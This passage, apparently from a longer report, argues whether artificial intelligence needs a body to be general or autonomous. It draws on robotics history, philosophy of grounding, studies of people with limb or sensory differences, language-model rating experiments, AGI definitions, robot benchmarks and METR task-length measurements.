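Rodney Brooks came to the same problem from building robots at MIT. *Intelligence Without Reason* (Brooks, 1991) describes the problems with earlier robots such as Shakey, which SRI built in the late 1960s, and the Stanford Cart. These robots used their sensors to build a model of their surroundings, made a plan within the model and then carried it out. They were very slow, even with the most powerful computers available and in rooms that researchers had simplified for them. The Cart also lost track of its position as shadows shifted with the sun.

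Brooks's first robot, Allen, kept checking its sensors instead of consulting a model. It needed much less computing than the Cart and did better at comparable tasks. Brooks summed up the lesson as "The world is its own best model." He also praised Pengi, a program by Philip Agre and David Chapman that played a video game. Pengi represented "the bee that is chasing me now", whichever bee that was, instead of keeping a record of every bee it met. But Pengi had no body, so it shows what a continuing loop of perceiving and acting can do without one.

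Brooks also thought that bodies are essential, for two reasons. First, researchers who test their ideas in simulation can fool themselves about how realistic the simulation is, whereas testing on a robot shows whether the ideas work in the real world. Second, he made an argument close to Harnad's. If a system explains each symbol with further symbols, the explanations never end, and Brooks thought that only physical contact with the world could end them.

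The first reason is a good one for machines that must act in physical spaces, but it doesn't apply to a machine that proves theorems, because a proof's correctness doesn't depend on whether its author can move around. Brooks would say that theorem-proving depends on simpler abilities. He pointed out that evolution took far longer to produce good perception and movement than to produce reasoning, and he inferred that perception and movement are a necessary basis for "higher-level" intellect. But computers have acquired these abilities in almost the opposite order, becoming good at chess and algebra long before they could reliably pick up a cup, a pattern known as Moravec's paradox. Machines therefore seem able to acquire reasoning without following the order in which evolution produced it.

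### Every known example has a body

Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim in *NeuroAI and Beyond*, which came out of an August 2025 workshop of neuroscientists, roboticists and AI researchers. They hypothesise that embodiment is necessary, though not necessarily sufficient, for generally intelligent agents. Their main support is that all the agents everyone agrees are intelligent have bodies. They add that the complex behaviour of animals such as octopuses and chimpanzees is evolutionarily continuous with the more advanced behaviour of humans. They allow that language models may already show "simulated" general intelligence, and suggest that a body may be the key to real general intelligence.

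Every agreed example of general intelligence has a body, but each also consists of cells, carries DNA and has a metabolism. Fellous and colleagues don't conclude that a general intelligence needs DNA. To single out the body, they need a reason to think that general intelligence depends on it and not on the other shared features.

The examples also come mostly from a time when organisms were the only complex information-processing systems, so the lack of bodiless intelligences is very weak evidence that they are impossible. Someone before the seventeenth century might have inferred that arithmetic requires a heart, because everything that could add had one. Every known case would have supported that inference until Blaise Pascal built his calculating machine in 1642.

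The list is also limited to agreed cases, so it leaves out language models, the obvious candidates for a counterexample. Some people doubt that language models understand the world precisely because the models have no bodies. Those doubts may be justified, but they helped decide what the list includes, so the list can't serve as independent evidence against language models.

Brooks was more careful about this than his reputation suggests. He wrote that the way humans are organised is obviously sufficient for intelligence, but that nobody knows whether it is necessary. Bakshi likewise treats human intelligence as a single example, and warns against using it to define intelligence in general.

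Fellous and colleagues' second argument is about learning. An agent that explores its surroundings, changes them and deals with the results gets the experience it needs to understand them, along with meaningful rewards and punishments. This is plausible, but the important part is the feedback, which a program can get from a compiler or a customer.

Their definition of embodiment makes the hypothesis weaker than it sounds. An embodied system may be "physical, biological, or simulated" if it senses and acts on an environment. They say this generally implies a body with a shape and physical limits, and also require an identity that persists over time. A language model with a browser would probably fail these conditions, but an animated creature in a physics simulation could meet them while running entirely on a server. The hypothesis could therefore be true even if a superintelligence never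 had physical limbs.

The philosopher Peter Wolfendale offers a way to sort this out. Wolfendale (2021), in *Artificial Bodies and the Promise of Abstraction*, distinguishes three jobs that a human body does for the mind:

- *incarnation*: it physically realises thinking, mostly in the brain
- *interaction*: it links thinking to an environment through feedback
- *immersion*: it provides an immediate practical grip on that environment, as when fingers fit themselves to a coffee cup without any planning.

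In humans, one body provides incarnation, interaction and immersion, so we can't tell from humans alone which of them intelligence depends on. Wolfendale thinks they can be separated. For instance, a brain in one place might control an android in another, and a virtual body might provide immersion. A language model on a server has incarnation, and a browser gives it interaction. It is less clear whether anything gives it immersion, or whether immersion would make it better at mathematics.

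### Ma and Narayanan's four properties

Ma and Narayanan agree with Harnad that symbols need a connection to something outside themselves, but they deny that a body has to provide it. They define grounding as whatever gives symbols consistent values that depend on a reality beyond the symbols, and embodiment as being present in physical space.

1. Anything that has motivation, can predict, understands causes and learns from experience is intelligent.
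2. None of these four properties requires a body.
3. All of them except prediction require grounding.
4. Therefore, intelligence requires grounding but not a body.

They chose the four properties by comparing five well-known definitions of intelligence, including Legg and Hutter's, and arguing that a system with all four properties would satisfy every definition.

*Motivation* requires a system to prefer some states to others. In Ma and Narayanan's view, a system that only predicts text learns which words go together but has no reason to rank one above another. It may learn that "loss" often appears near "profit" without treating either as a goal. Something outside the symbols has to supply the ranking, but a bank balance or a person's approval could do so.

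*Prediction* is the exception. Language models learn to predict text from text alone, and they do it well enough to pass versions of the Turing test. Ma and Narayanan conclude from this that prediction needs neither a body nor grounding.

Understanding causes requires a system to act and see what changes. Someone who only read old weather diaries would notice that umbrellas and rain go together, but they could find out that umbrellas don't cause rain by opening one on a dry day. A program can run the same kind of test by changing one line of code and rerunning the code to see whether an error disappears. The environment has to follow consistent rules, but they don't have to be the laws of physics.

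Learning from experience requires a way to tell good results from bad ones, which grounding provides, and a method for getting more of the good ones. Trial and error can be that method, as it was for the programs that learned to play chess and Go better than any human without handling physical pieces.

Ma and Narayanan argue more convincingly that intelligence doesn't require a body than that it requires grounding. For the first claim, they only have to describe something that has no body but has properties sufficient for intelligence. The second requires showing that nothing could be intelligent without the properties that depend on grounding, and their first premise is only that the four properties together are sufficient. They add that prediction alone wouldn't satisfy any of the five definitions, which supports the second claim but makes it depend on those definitions.

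Ma and Narayanan's bodiless agent, the language model that earns money online, runs on a server. It stores its memory as notes in files and writes its own software tools. A cooperative human sets the goal, answers the agent's questions and follows its instructions, such as to transfer money or get past a website's check for bots, but contributes no ideas. Ma and Narayanan assume that computing and electricity cost almost nothing, and argue that an ideal version of this agent could complete tasks as complex as its human helper could.

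This thought experiment doesn't show that anyone can build such an agent. But those who think understanding the world requires a body now need to say where the plan would fail without one. The helper's tasks require fingers or a passport, but they don't seem to require any understanding that the agent lacks.

One objection is that digital environments are too crude. The physical world is continuous and rich, and people know many things from experience that they can't put into words, such as how to keep a bicycle upright. Ma and Narayanan reply with the sampling theorem, which says that a signal with no frequencies above *f* can be reconstructed exactly from samples taken more than 2*f* times a second. People can hear frequencies up to about 20,000 hertz, so slightly more than 40,000 samples a second can capture everything audible, and compact discs use 44,100. Digital signals can therefore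 be as fine as human senses require. Text is much coarser, but an agent can also take in sound and pictures.

The theorem deals with what an agent can receive, but the bicycle example is partly about what an agent can do. Ma and Narayanan deny that intelligence requires a body in principle. They hold that a system can be intelligent without physical intuition, and that programs can learn some of it from video. But they accept that a body makes such learning far more efficient and may be the only practical way to do it. They also expect that AI will probably become intelligent in bodied systems first, because realistic digital environments are so hard to build. That expectation now seems to concede too much, at least for intellectual work, because the systems that proved famous conjectures in 2026 had no robot bodies.

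### Whose body does the grounding?

Whether grounding a symbol requires a body depends on the symbol. An agent on a server can delete a file, try to open it and get an error. It has then acted on what the phrase "deleted file" refers to, without needing a body. The same is true of "broken link" and "unpaid invoice".

The word "horse" is different, because the agent is connected to horses through photographs that people took and descriptions by people who have ridden or fed them. That connection required human bodies, but not a body of the agent's own. People rely on such connections too. Hardly anyone has visited Antarctica or handled a kidney, yet we can talk sensibly about both because others have.

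Harnad's theory allows for words that people learn at second hand, such as "zebra" in the example above, but requires the basic ones to rest on the learner's own senses. So the disagreement is about whether second-hand contact can be enough for the basic words too. Ma and Narayanan decline to say whether text alone can ground meaning, since they think something has to ground it either way. The question is partly empirical, because if second-hand contact isn't enough, language models should make mistakes that people with bodies don't.

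Researchers who study how the senses shape concepts distinguish grounding from having a body. *Issues in Grounded Cognition and How to Solve Them* lists three influences on a concept: the situation, such as which way someone's head is turned; the body, such as whether they are left-handed; and regularities in the environment, such as gravity always pulling downwards. A digital agent has nothing much like left-handedness, but it has rough counterparts to the other two influences. It has one page open rather than another, and in its environment a wrong password never works.

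Grounding, then, is contact with something that can prove a system wrong. A body is one way to get that contact, and grounding words about physical things has usually involved a body, though not necessarily the system's own. Bodies have therefore played an important part in producing what a language model knows. Dreyfus made the stronger claim that a system needs its own body to learn to generalise as people do.

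Bakshi, who works at a law firm in New Delhi, lists embodiment as one of 23 requirements for general intelligence and considers the evidence for it from AI, anthropology, law and economics. He concludes that the strong claim, that a system can't achieve general intelligence without a body, "goes beyond the available evidence". He defends the more moderate claim that bodies provide mental structures that a system can't get from training on language alone.

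This verdict is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. Bakshi says he keeps a requirement on the list only if any general intelligence would need it, and by his own account nobody has shown this for embodiment. His evidence is also about humans. He cites George Lakoff and Mark Johnson, who argue that people build abstract concepts from physical ones, as when we "grasp" an idea. We may well have acquired the concepts this way, but a foreigner can learn what "grasp an argument" means without thinking about hands. Bakshi also cites the neurologist Antonio Damasio, whose patients could still reason logically but made poor decisions because they had lost access to signals from their bodies. These patients still had bodies but lacked a way to use the signals in making decisions. In a machine, something other than bodily signals might guide decisions.

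### Evidence from people

If thinking depends on particular parts of the body, people who have lacked those parts since birth or infancy should think less well. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing wrote that we need not worry too much about giving a learning machine legs or eyes, because Helen Keller's example showed that education is possible as long as teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions. Keller lost her sight and hearing before she was two, but later earned a degree and wrote books.

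Turing had been more doubtful in 1948. Brooks quotes his remark from that year that learning languages seemed to depend "rather too much on sense organs and locomotion" for a machine to manage it. Turing recommended starting with games and codebreaking, which need little contact with the outside world. Language models have since learned languages without sense organs or locomotion, which shows that his 1950 view was closer to the truth.

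But Keller's case is weaker evidence than Turing suggests. She could still touch, taste, smell and move. In her own account, she first grasped what words were when her teacher ran water over one of her hands while spelling "water" into the other, which is a clear example of grounding in Harnad's sense. Her life shows that a person can become highly educated without sight or hearing, but not whether anyone could do so without a body.

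Studies of blindness support a similar conclusion. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) cites work showing that people born with limited vision can represent colour concepts much as sighted people do. They can't have learned this by looking, so much of it presumably comes from what other people say. Wolfendale gives a more striking example, the blind mathematician Bernard Morin. In the 1950s Stephen Smale proved that a sphere can, in a mathematical sense, turn inside out without creasing, but nobody could picture how. Morin was one of the mathematicians who eventually worked it out.

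Research on movement tests Brooks's view more directly. Some psychologists think we understand other people's actions by covertly imitating them, so that seeing someone reach for a cup activates our own plan for reaching. If so, people who have never had hands should find it harder to interpret hand movements. Gilles Vannuscorps and Alfonso Caramazza tested this in *Typical action perception and interpretation without motor simulation* (2016). In eight experiments, they compared a small group of people born with absent or severely shortened arms with people who had typical arms. The tasks included recognising arm and hand actions, predicting how they would continue and remembering them. Although individuals varied, the people without typical arms generally did as well as the others.

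They also made the same mistake as other people, who tend to see a moving arm as slightly further along than it really is, unless that would put it in an awkward position. Psychologists had taken this mistake as a sign that observers were simulating the movement with their own bodies. But people who have never had such arms make it too, so they must be able to learn how arms bend by watching.

Spinal muscular atrophy is a genetic disease that weakens the muscles, and children with the more severe forms never walk. In a study of 96 children and adolescents with the disease, von Gontard and colleagues (2002) found that their average intelligence scores were no lower than those of healthy siblings and other healthy children. The result bears on Jean Piaget's view, which Bakshi cites, that infants build their first concepts by acting on objects. Some of the 96 had milder forms and could walk,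 and even severely affected infants can usually move their eyes and fingers a little. But if intelligence depended heavily on how much a child can explore, the children with the disease should have scored lower on average.

All these people had bodies, so the results cannot refute the claim that intelligence requires one. No study could, since nobody has ever grown up without any senses or movement. The results are more relevant to the claim about learning, because they suggest that no particular sense or limb is essential and that a learner can make up for a missing one, often through language. Someone who thinks a body is necessary can reply that some minimum is still required. But that minimum seems to be low, and the closer it is to a channel for receiving and sending signals, the more it resembles what a server already has.

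### Evidence from language models

Language models let researchers study a learner with no senses. Xu and colleagues compared four models' ratings of about 4,400 words with people's. The human ratings came from earlier psychology studies, in which thousands of people rated words on numerical scales. Some of the scales have no direct link to the senses or movement, such as how exciting a word is or how easily it brings a picture to mind. Others measure how much people experience a thing through a given sense, or through actions with a given part of the body. For example, someone might rate "flower" high for smell and low for actions with the torso. The models received much the same instructions as the people had.

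People don't fully agree with one another about such things, so Xu and colleagues compared the models with that level of agreement. For each scale, they tested whether a model agreed with individual people less than those people agreed with one another. The table shows the number of scales on which they found no evidence that the model agreed less.

| Model | Neither sensory nor motor (7 scales) | Sensory (6 scales) | Motor (5 scales) |
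|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | 2 | 0 | 0 |

They also compared the overall pattern of similarities between words. Pasta and roses both have a strong smell, for example, but people consider pasta more like noodles because of its look and taste. Here too, the models matched people best on the scales unrelated to the senses and movement. GPT-4 and Gemini, which were trained on pictures as well as text, matched people better than the other two models did on scales related to vision, though they also differed from those models in other ways.

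The results support Bakshi's moderate claim for the models of that time. Training on text left gaps where someone who thinks bodies matter would expect them. But the ratings measure how well a model can report typical human experience. A poor score on actions with the torso reflects a real mistake about people, which might matter to a novelist or a physiotherapist, but it is weak evidence about whether the model could design a chair.

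The gaps may also be easier to fill than the theory of embodiment suggests. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, a small model that did badly on the same kind of ratings. They measured how closely its pattern of similarities between words matched the human pattern, on a scale from 0 (no match) to 1 (a perfect match). For English words it scored 0.19. After further training on people's ratings of about 2,400 English words, it scored 0.72 on a test of some 1,600 words.

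A version of the model trained on Dutch ratings scored 0.58 on English words, so the model hadn't just memorised the answers to one test. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, yet this version also improved on movement, from 0.11 to 0.35. The gains were smallest for taste and smell, probably because most words have almost nothing to do with either, leaving the model little to learn from.

In a further experiment, Wu and colleagues trained another version on the same kind of information, written as questions and answers. Its ratings improved much less, and on five of the eleven scales, including hearing and smell, they were no better than the original model's. Some of the other versions' success may therefore come from learning how people use a rating scale rather than from learning more about flowers or shouting.

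Even so, the improvement came from a list of words and numbers. No version of the model had smelled or lifted anything, so for this task at least, human-like answers were possible without that experience. The numbers did come from people who had smelled and lifted things, so the model again depended indirectly on human bodies. For an engineer deciding what to build, a few thousand ratings are much cheaper than a robot. Wu and colleagues chose the method partly because training on several kinds of sensory data takes so much data and computing.

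## Whether software-only systems can be general

General intelligence means learning and performing well across a wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones. A model that rates the smell of a flower much as people do has learned something about people, but that ability alone does not make it generally intelligent. People disagree about whether the range of tasks has to include physical work, so part of the dispute about software is over which tasks to count. If physical work is required, a system with no robot body does not qualify, whatever else it can do.

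### Definitions with and without physical tasks

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) counts an AI as artificial general intelligence (AGI) if its mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. It divides these abilities into ten domains worth 10% each: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing long-term memories, because it couldn't keep learning from its experiences.

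Hendrycks and colleagues leave motor skills and touch out of their definition of AGI because they want to measure the mind "rather than the quality of its actuators or sensors". But they took their domains from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, which has a longer list. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) counts 16 broad abilities in the theory, including touch, smell and skilled movement. Leaving some of these out was a choice about how to define AGI rather than a finding about intelligence. Their reason is also only partly convincing, because skilled movement depends on the mind as well as the body. A person catching a ball needs a hand and a brain that can work out where the ball will land, and a robot with excellent motors can still be clumsy if it controls them poorly.

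*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the definition also doesn't settle whether a system that performs well only when somebody prompts it would qualify.

An older framework, *Levels of AGI* (Morris et al., 2023), treated generality as a matter of degree. As *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) explains, it distinguished depth (how well a system performs particular tasks) from breadth (how many kinds of task it can handle). Physical skills would add breadth, but the framework didn't require them.

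Other people require a general system to have physical abilities. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed testing whether a machine can enter an unfamiliar kitchen and work out how to make coffee. This is a good test of common sense because every kitchen is different, so nobody can program the location of the mugs in advance. A much stricter definition counts a system as general only if it is at least as good as a human at everything. Hendrycks and colleagues use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for a system that does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people.

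Imagine a system that outperforms every human expert at all desk work but can't make coffee.

| Standard | Are physical tasks required? | Does the imagined system meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| AGI, as Hendrycks and colleagues define it | No | Yes, if its desk skills cover all ten domains |
| *Levels of AGI* | No | Yes, though coffee-making would add breadth |
| Wozniak's coffee test | Yes | No |
| As good as a human at everything | Yes | No |
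| Replacement AI | Yes | No |
| Superintelligence, in Good's sense of surpassing all "intellectual activities" | No | Yes |

The imagined system could therefore be a superintelligence without being generally intelligent by Wozniak's test. Two people could agree about everything the system can do and still disagree about whether to call it general. Someone who says that software can't be general because it can't make coffee is defining "general", and that definition gives us no reason to expect the software to fail at chemistry.

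"Can't make coffee" is also ambiguous. It could describe a system that has no arms but would make excellent coffee if engineers connected it to a robot, or one that would drop the cup even with a robot body. By Chalmers's standard, which also counts untried abilities, only the second system lacks a skill. Stephen Hawking was unable to make coffee for most of his career, and nobody took this as evidence against his general intelligence. Passing the test would also be weak evidence of general intelligence, since engineers might build a robot that could make coffee in any kitchen and do nothing else.

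### Hard proofs and easy pictures

The systems of 2026 are far better than people at some desk work and surprisingly unreliable at other desk work. On 26 October, OpenAI announced that its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge posed in 1991. When a ring of ripples closes in on a point, it rises to a sharp peak. The conjecture says, roughly, that such peaks are brief, so waves are much smoother on average over time than at their worst moments. According to Veja's *Entenda anúncio da OpenAI, criadora do ChatGPT, sobre a resolução de três*, mathematicians had proved it only in two dimensions, in 2019. OpenAI's models proved it in every dimension, and the proof now exists in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* notes that the proof also settles two other famous problems in every dimension,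 Stein's restriction conjecture and the Kakeya conjecture.

In September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for how fluids move. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that roughly 10,000 agents worked on it, at a cost of millions of dollars. So systems with no physical experience of fluids solved a problem that the best mathematicians had failed to solve.

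This is direct evidence that software can surpass people in a very demanding field. It is weaker evidence of generality, because mathematics is only one field, and unusual in that a program can check its own work. Still, the skill doesn't require a system built for mathematics. OpenAI reported in May 2026 that a general-purpose reasoning model had settled the unit distance problem, an open problem in geometry, without training aimed specifically at mathematics.

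On Hendrycks and colleagues' scale, these proofs would add no points for mathematics, because GPT-5 already had full marks. The scale rewards breadth by design, so a system can't make up for weak visual ability by proving more theorems.

Current models are not reliable at interpreting images. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. For example, a model has to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them, or list the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of a question.

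Simple arithmetic explains part of this drop. If a model is right 97% of the time and its mistakes are random, it will get four questions in a row right about 89% of the time (0.97⁴ ≈ 0.89). But an employer would expect someone who can count mugs to count them correctly every time, and a system that does a million small tasks a day with 97% accuracy would make about 30,000 mistakes a day.

Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text. Models probably go wrong less often in ordinary use than on the exam, because Kelly and colleagues built it from questions that at least one earlier model had failed. But the weakness is real, and it is roughly where someone who thinks intelligence needs a body would expect it.

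It is less clear that a body would fix the model's errors in counting mugs. A robot running the same model would use the same visual system. It could lean closer or walk round the table, but a program without a body can enlarge part of a photograph. People can also count mugs in photographs without touching them.

### Informational and physical states

*Physical AI* (2026), a monograph by a team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, classifies agents by what their actions change. A digital agent mainly changes informational states, for example by writing text, editing files or running code. A physical agent changes physical states, such as the position of an arm or the speed of a drone. Editing a file also moves electric charge in a drive, but the user cares about the file's contents. According to the monograph, both kinds of agent may reason and plan, so these abilities don't distinguish them.

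The team describes a physical agent mathematically. Let *x*ₜ be the physical state of the agent and its surroundings at step *t*, *a*ₜ the action it takes, and *B* its body, including its sensors, motors and onboard computers. The next state then follows the probabilities

*x*ₜ₊₁ ~ *p*(*x*ₜ₊₁ | *x*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *B*).

These are probabilities because the same push may move a cup further on one occasion than on another. The agent chooses its action with a policy π,

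*a*ₜ ~ π(*a*ₜ | *o*₀, …, *o*ₜ, *m*ₜ, *g*, *c*ₜ, *B*),

where the *o*'s are its observations so far, *m*ₜ is its memory, *g* its goal and *c*ₜ the current constraints, such as a rule against entering a certain room. The body appears in both formulas. With a two-fingered gripper, the best way to lift a mug may be by the handle, while a robot with stiff hands may do better to squeeze the sides between its palms. Part of an agent's skill is therefore skill with a particular body.

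Physical work also requires quick reactions, and its mistakes can be irreversible. To pick up a glass, a robot has to judge its weight, notice when it starts to slip and tighten its grip in time. If it spills a chemical, it can't go back to a saved state. These problems are more common for physical agents, but digital agents face them too. A program that trades shares has to act in time and can't take back a bad purchase.

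Whether a system counts as a physical agent depends largely on its connections. *Physical AI* includes systems that monitor traffic and adjust the signals in response, although these have no limbs. Engineers could make a language model on a server part of such a system by connecting it to the lights, without changing its weights. A model that controls a robot produces only data, which motors turn into movement, so the physical agent is the model and robot together. Gemini Robotics 2.5, which Google DeepMind announced in November 2026, runs on cloud servers, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*, so its commands must reach the robot over a network.

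### Changing the robot and changing the model

If a system is bad at physical work, it may lack intelligence or it may only lack good equipment. One way to find out is to give the same model better equipment.

*OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* (Laurente-Ticong) describes an experiment of this kind by the robot evaluator Robocurve. OpenAI's Astra model had to stand three bottles upright with real robot arms. With the original control software, it succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts and took a median of 16.6 minutes. Robocurve then gave it tools for adjusting the arms' speed and sending several commands at once. The same model succeeded in all 10 attempts, in a median of 4 minutes.

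*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) compares general language models across many robots and ways of controlling them. When the models had to drive the joints themselves, they mostly failed. None could get a humanoid off the floor, and the best completed only 5.5% of a set of kitchen tasks with a robot arm. They did much better when they gave directions to a separate, pretrained controller that moved the joints. Berman and colleagues concluded that a model's score depends as much on the robot and the controls as on the model. The models were also too slow to control the legged robots in real time, which would take about 83 commands a second. They managed at most 0.4, so the researchers paused the simulation while the models worked out each move.

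Changing the model while keeping the same robot also makes a large difference. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* reports that success on another Robocurve task, placing a block in a bowl, rose from 5% with Anthropic's Fable 5 to 95% with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In November 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had nine language models control the same simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model wrote code to direct the robot, and a separate controller kept it balanced. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. With credit for partly finished tasks, it averaged 71 out of 100, while the lowest-scoring model got 29.

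The failures in that test seem to reflect a lack of skill more than a lack of equipment. All nine models got full marks for steering the robot through a warehouse without disturbing the packages. None of them got any laundry into a washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher they placed five dishes in the rack. The robot had three-fingered hands, but the models only ever got a box onto a shelf by pressing it between the palms. In a separate experiment, seven of the nine broke a dish at least once, although the researchers had told them it was fragile.

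So the distinction between informational and physical action is partly a difference in equipment, but physical action also requires an ability that a program may have or lack. Someone who counts that ability as intelligence can fairly say that these models are less general than an ordinary person who does the laundry, though Hendrycks and colleagues would leave the ability out of the score.

Models with special training for robots can be much more reliable. With Gemini Robotics 2.5, the humanoid robot Apollo 2 worked on production lines at two Mercedes-Benz factories, in Hungary and Germany. According to Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz y publica una prueba* (2026), it took metal brackets from bins and placed them on trays in the order each vehicle needed, succeeding 96% of the time. This was a single job in a pilot test, after a few weeks of extra training,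 so the result gives little indication of how many other jobs the robot could do. Carolina Parada, DeepMind's head of robotics, says developers have to choose between maximum accuracy in specific situations and the ability to do many different tasks.

### Two readings of the robot results

Dreyfus thought that a neural network with no body, and so no front or back, would almost certainly not generalise as people do. If he was right, the language models in these tests should have got lost in the warehouse, because they learned mainly from stored data and then had to control bodies that were not their own. Their success there counts against the claim that a system has to develop in a body before it can navigate.

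A defender of the claim could point out that Artificial Analysis gave each model five practice runs per task, but that is very little experience compared with the years a child spends crawling and walking. The separate balance controller is a better objection, because it did work that the language models mostly couldn't do in Berman and colleagues' tests. These models lacked an important physical skill, but it was balancing, not planning a route.

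Defenders might also say that a model has a body as soon as it controls a robot, so the result can't count against them. Even a simulated body may be enough under Fellous and colleagues' definition. But the model had most of the relevant abilities before anyone connected it to the robot, and the connection lasted only for the test. *Robot-Use Agents* suggests that AI agents may soon be able to use any internet-connected robot as a tool, much as they already use software. An agent that could borrow a robot temporarily would need access to bodies for some of its work, a much weaker requirement than needing a body to think.

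The Mercedes-Benz result is better evidence for the other side, because Gemini Robotics 2.5 didn't learn its job from text. Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026) describes training on real demonstrations, thousands of simulated trials, and 5,000 hours of object-handling data that gave different robots a shared sense of touch. Pete Florence, who runs the robotics company Generalist, told Understanding Robots that real generalisation in its latest model comes from physical data as well as the underlying language model. Rodney Brooks goes further, saying in an article quoted in *Can bolting LLMs onto robots improve the robots' performance* that language "is not related to the hard problems of robotics in any way".

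Brooks is right about some of the problems. On RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated robot tasks, GPT-6 Astra excelled at tasks that required general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles into the largest possible number. According to Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs*, it struggled with precise movements, while the best specialised robot models had the opposite strengths. But a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen also has the hard problem of working out what to do, and language models are useful for that.

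The evidence on whether robots need particular senses, such as touch, is mixed. *Physical AI* describes a robot hand that had to turn a knob, move a pan and add salt. In the salt step, when its fingers were hidden from the camera, it succeeded in 75% of attempts with a sense of touch and 15% without. In another experiment, adding touch to a system that mainly chose where to reach and place things lowered its success rate from 95% to 82%. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, the designer of a set of robot challenges says he had expected inserting a key and spreading peanut butter to require force sensors. Robots without such sensors did both by sight after more demonstrations. Touch helps when a robot can't see what it needs to know, but more practice data can sometimes replace it.

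Much of the useful experience can also come from bodies other than the robot's own. *Physical AI* describes EgoScale, a project in which researchers trained a robot system on videos of people using their hands before training it on robot data. As they increased the videos from 1,000 to 20,000 hours, the system's average task-completion score rose from 0.30 to 0.71. That experience came from people's bodies, as did the descriptions of horses and rain in a language model's training text. But what a system learns for one body doesn't always transfer well to another. A control system trained with one robotic hand got only 40% of the way through its tasks, on average, when researchers moved it to a different hand without further training.

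These results concern how well a system controls a body, and few people deny that practice with bodies helps with that. Evidence that such practice also improves performance on tasks that don't involve controlling a body would give much stronger support to the claim that general intelligence needs one. Researchers could train two models that differ only in whether part of their data comes from controlling a robot, then compare them at counting mugs in photographs or finding the flaw in a plan for getting a piano upstairs. If the robot-trained model did clearly better, and no amount of extra text, pictures or video closed the gap, that would be good evidence that physical experience provides something general that software can't get another way.

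## Whether software-only systems can be autonomous

A system could be good at every kind of desk work and still need people to assign the work, correct its mistakes and pay for its electricity. People who say that software can't be autonomous may have any of these kinds of dependence in mind. *Task autonomy* is the ability to finish long tasks unaided, *goal autonomy* is having goals that originate in the system itself, and *material self-sufficiency* is the ability to maintain its own hardware and energy supply without people. A system can have some of these without the others. A bacterium feeds and repairs itself but can't do office work. A freelance programmer has both task and goal autonomy, since she chooses her own projects and finishes them alone, but she depends on farmers for food.

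### How long a task can software finish?

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, measures task autonomy by comparing models with people. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced its measure, the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. METR times people on a set of mostly software tasks, gives the same tasks to a model and fits an S-shaped curve to the results. In its simplest form, the chance of success on a task that takes people a time *t* is

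*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

where *h* is the model's time horizon and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With *h* = 2 hours and β = 1, a model would complete 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. A person would need more than three working days for a 27-hour task, though a model may need far less time. Another year at that rate would make the horizon about ten times as long, or nearly seven working weeks.

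The trend is clearer than the figure for any one model. In a January update, METR (2026) estimated a time horizon of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729. Changing the set of tasks raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55% and lowered that for an early version of GPT-4 by 57%. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks listed as taking eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the other 26.

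Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are unrealistic. A program scores them, they involve no other agents, and few have penalties for mistakes, whereas an employee often has to deal with colleagues and can lose a customer through one careless email.

Data from inside AI companies partly answer this objection. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, unaided, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) notes that some of the improvement may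 reflect a change in which tasks researchers chose to hand over.

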